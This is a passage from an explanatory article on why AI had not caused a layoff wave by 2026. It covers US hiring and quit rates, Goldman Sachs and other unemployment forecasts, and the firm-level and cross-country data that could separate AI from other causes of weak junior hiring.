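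AI could reduce employment through any of these hiring channels without layoffs. US employers made 5.4 million hires in September 2026, equal to 3.4% of all payroll jobs. If that rate fell to 3.3% and people left their jobs as often as before, employers would have about 1.9 million fewer workers after a year. In practice, fewer people leave when openings are scarce. There were about 349,000 fewer quits a month than workers' dissatisfaction would predict, according to a report by the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor that Carbonaro cites.

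### Why no layoff wave came in 2026

Employers dismissed only about 1% of their workers in September 2026, although some forecasters had expected mass layoffs that year. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. Goldman Sachs expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last one more year and AI displacement to have a larger effect after that, as reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

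Goldman's explanation rests on its finding that routine jobs have disappeared mostly in recessions. Its economists forecast growth of 2.4% in 2027 and no recession, so they expect firms to have little reason to restructure yet. But a year without large job losses would also fit the view that AI replaces few people, so only a recession would distinguish the two explanations.

The sceptics quoted alongside Goldman think the calm reflects how work is organised. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to shrink the core of many jobs while people spend more time checking and supervising. The political writer Richard Hanania suggests that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to share the blame. His argument is more compatible with Goldman's than it appears, because a firm that can afford to keep such staff while it is profitable may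 not be able to if it loses money in a recession.

Other forecasters also expect no sharp rise in unemployment in 2027. JPMorgan's researchers expect a rate near 4.1%, professional forecasters surveyed by the Philadelphia Fed expect an average of 4.3%, and the Congressional Budget Office expects 4.5%. If they are right, unemployment would have to more than double between the end of 2027 and May 2030 to reach even the low end of Amodei's forecast.

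### Data that would tell the explanations apart

Better records of which firms use AI, and for what, would help most. Researchers could then compare similar firms in the same industry before and after they hand tasks over to AI. The comparison would be more convincing if firms started at different times by chance, for example because a supplier introduced a product in one region before another. Otherwise, a difference in hiring might reflect the kind of firm that chooses to adopt AI.

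| If the main cause is | Future data should show |
|---|---|
| High interest rates | Young people's hiring recovering in exposed jobs after borrowing has been cheap for a year or two |
| Pandemic over-hiring | The gap levelling off, with no further decline among people who entered work after 2023 |
| Ageing and immigration | Faster wage growth, and unfilled vacancies in exposed and unexposed jobs alike |
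| Remote work | Junior hiring recovering at firms that bring staff back to the office, even if they use AI heavily |
| AI | Less junior hiring at firms that automate tasks than at similar firms that don't, with output holding up |

AI and weak demand can both reduce hiring, and data on output can help researchers distinguish between them. A firm that loses customers produces less, while a firm that replaces workers with AI should produce at least as much as before. Researchers would have to follow output for several years, since a firm may cut staff before its new systems work well.

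Comparisons between countries would help too, because interest rates, immigration and the pandemic boom differed between them, while the same AI models became available almost everywhere. If young people's employment fell in the same occupations across many countries, and fell furthest where firms used AI most, explanations based on American conditions would be much less convincing. Danish figures show a fall in the same occupations, but so far they do not show a larger fall where firms used AI most.
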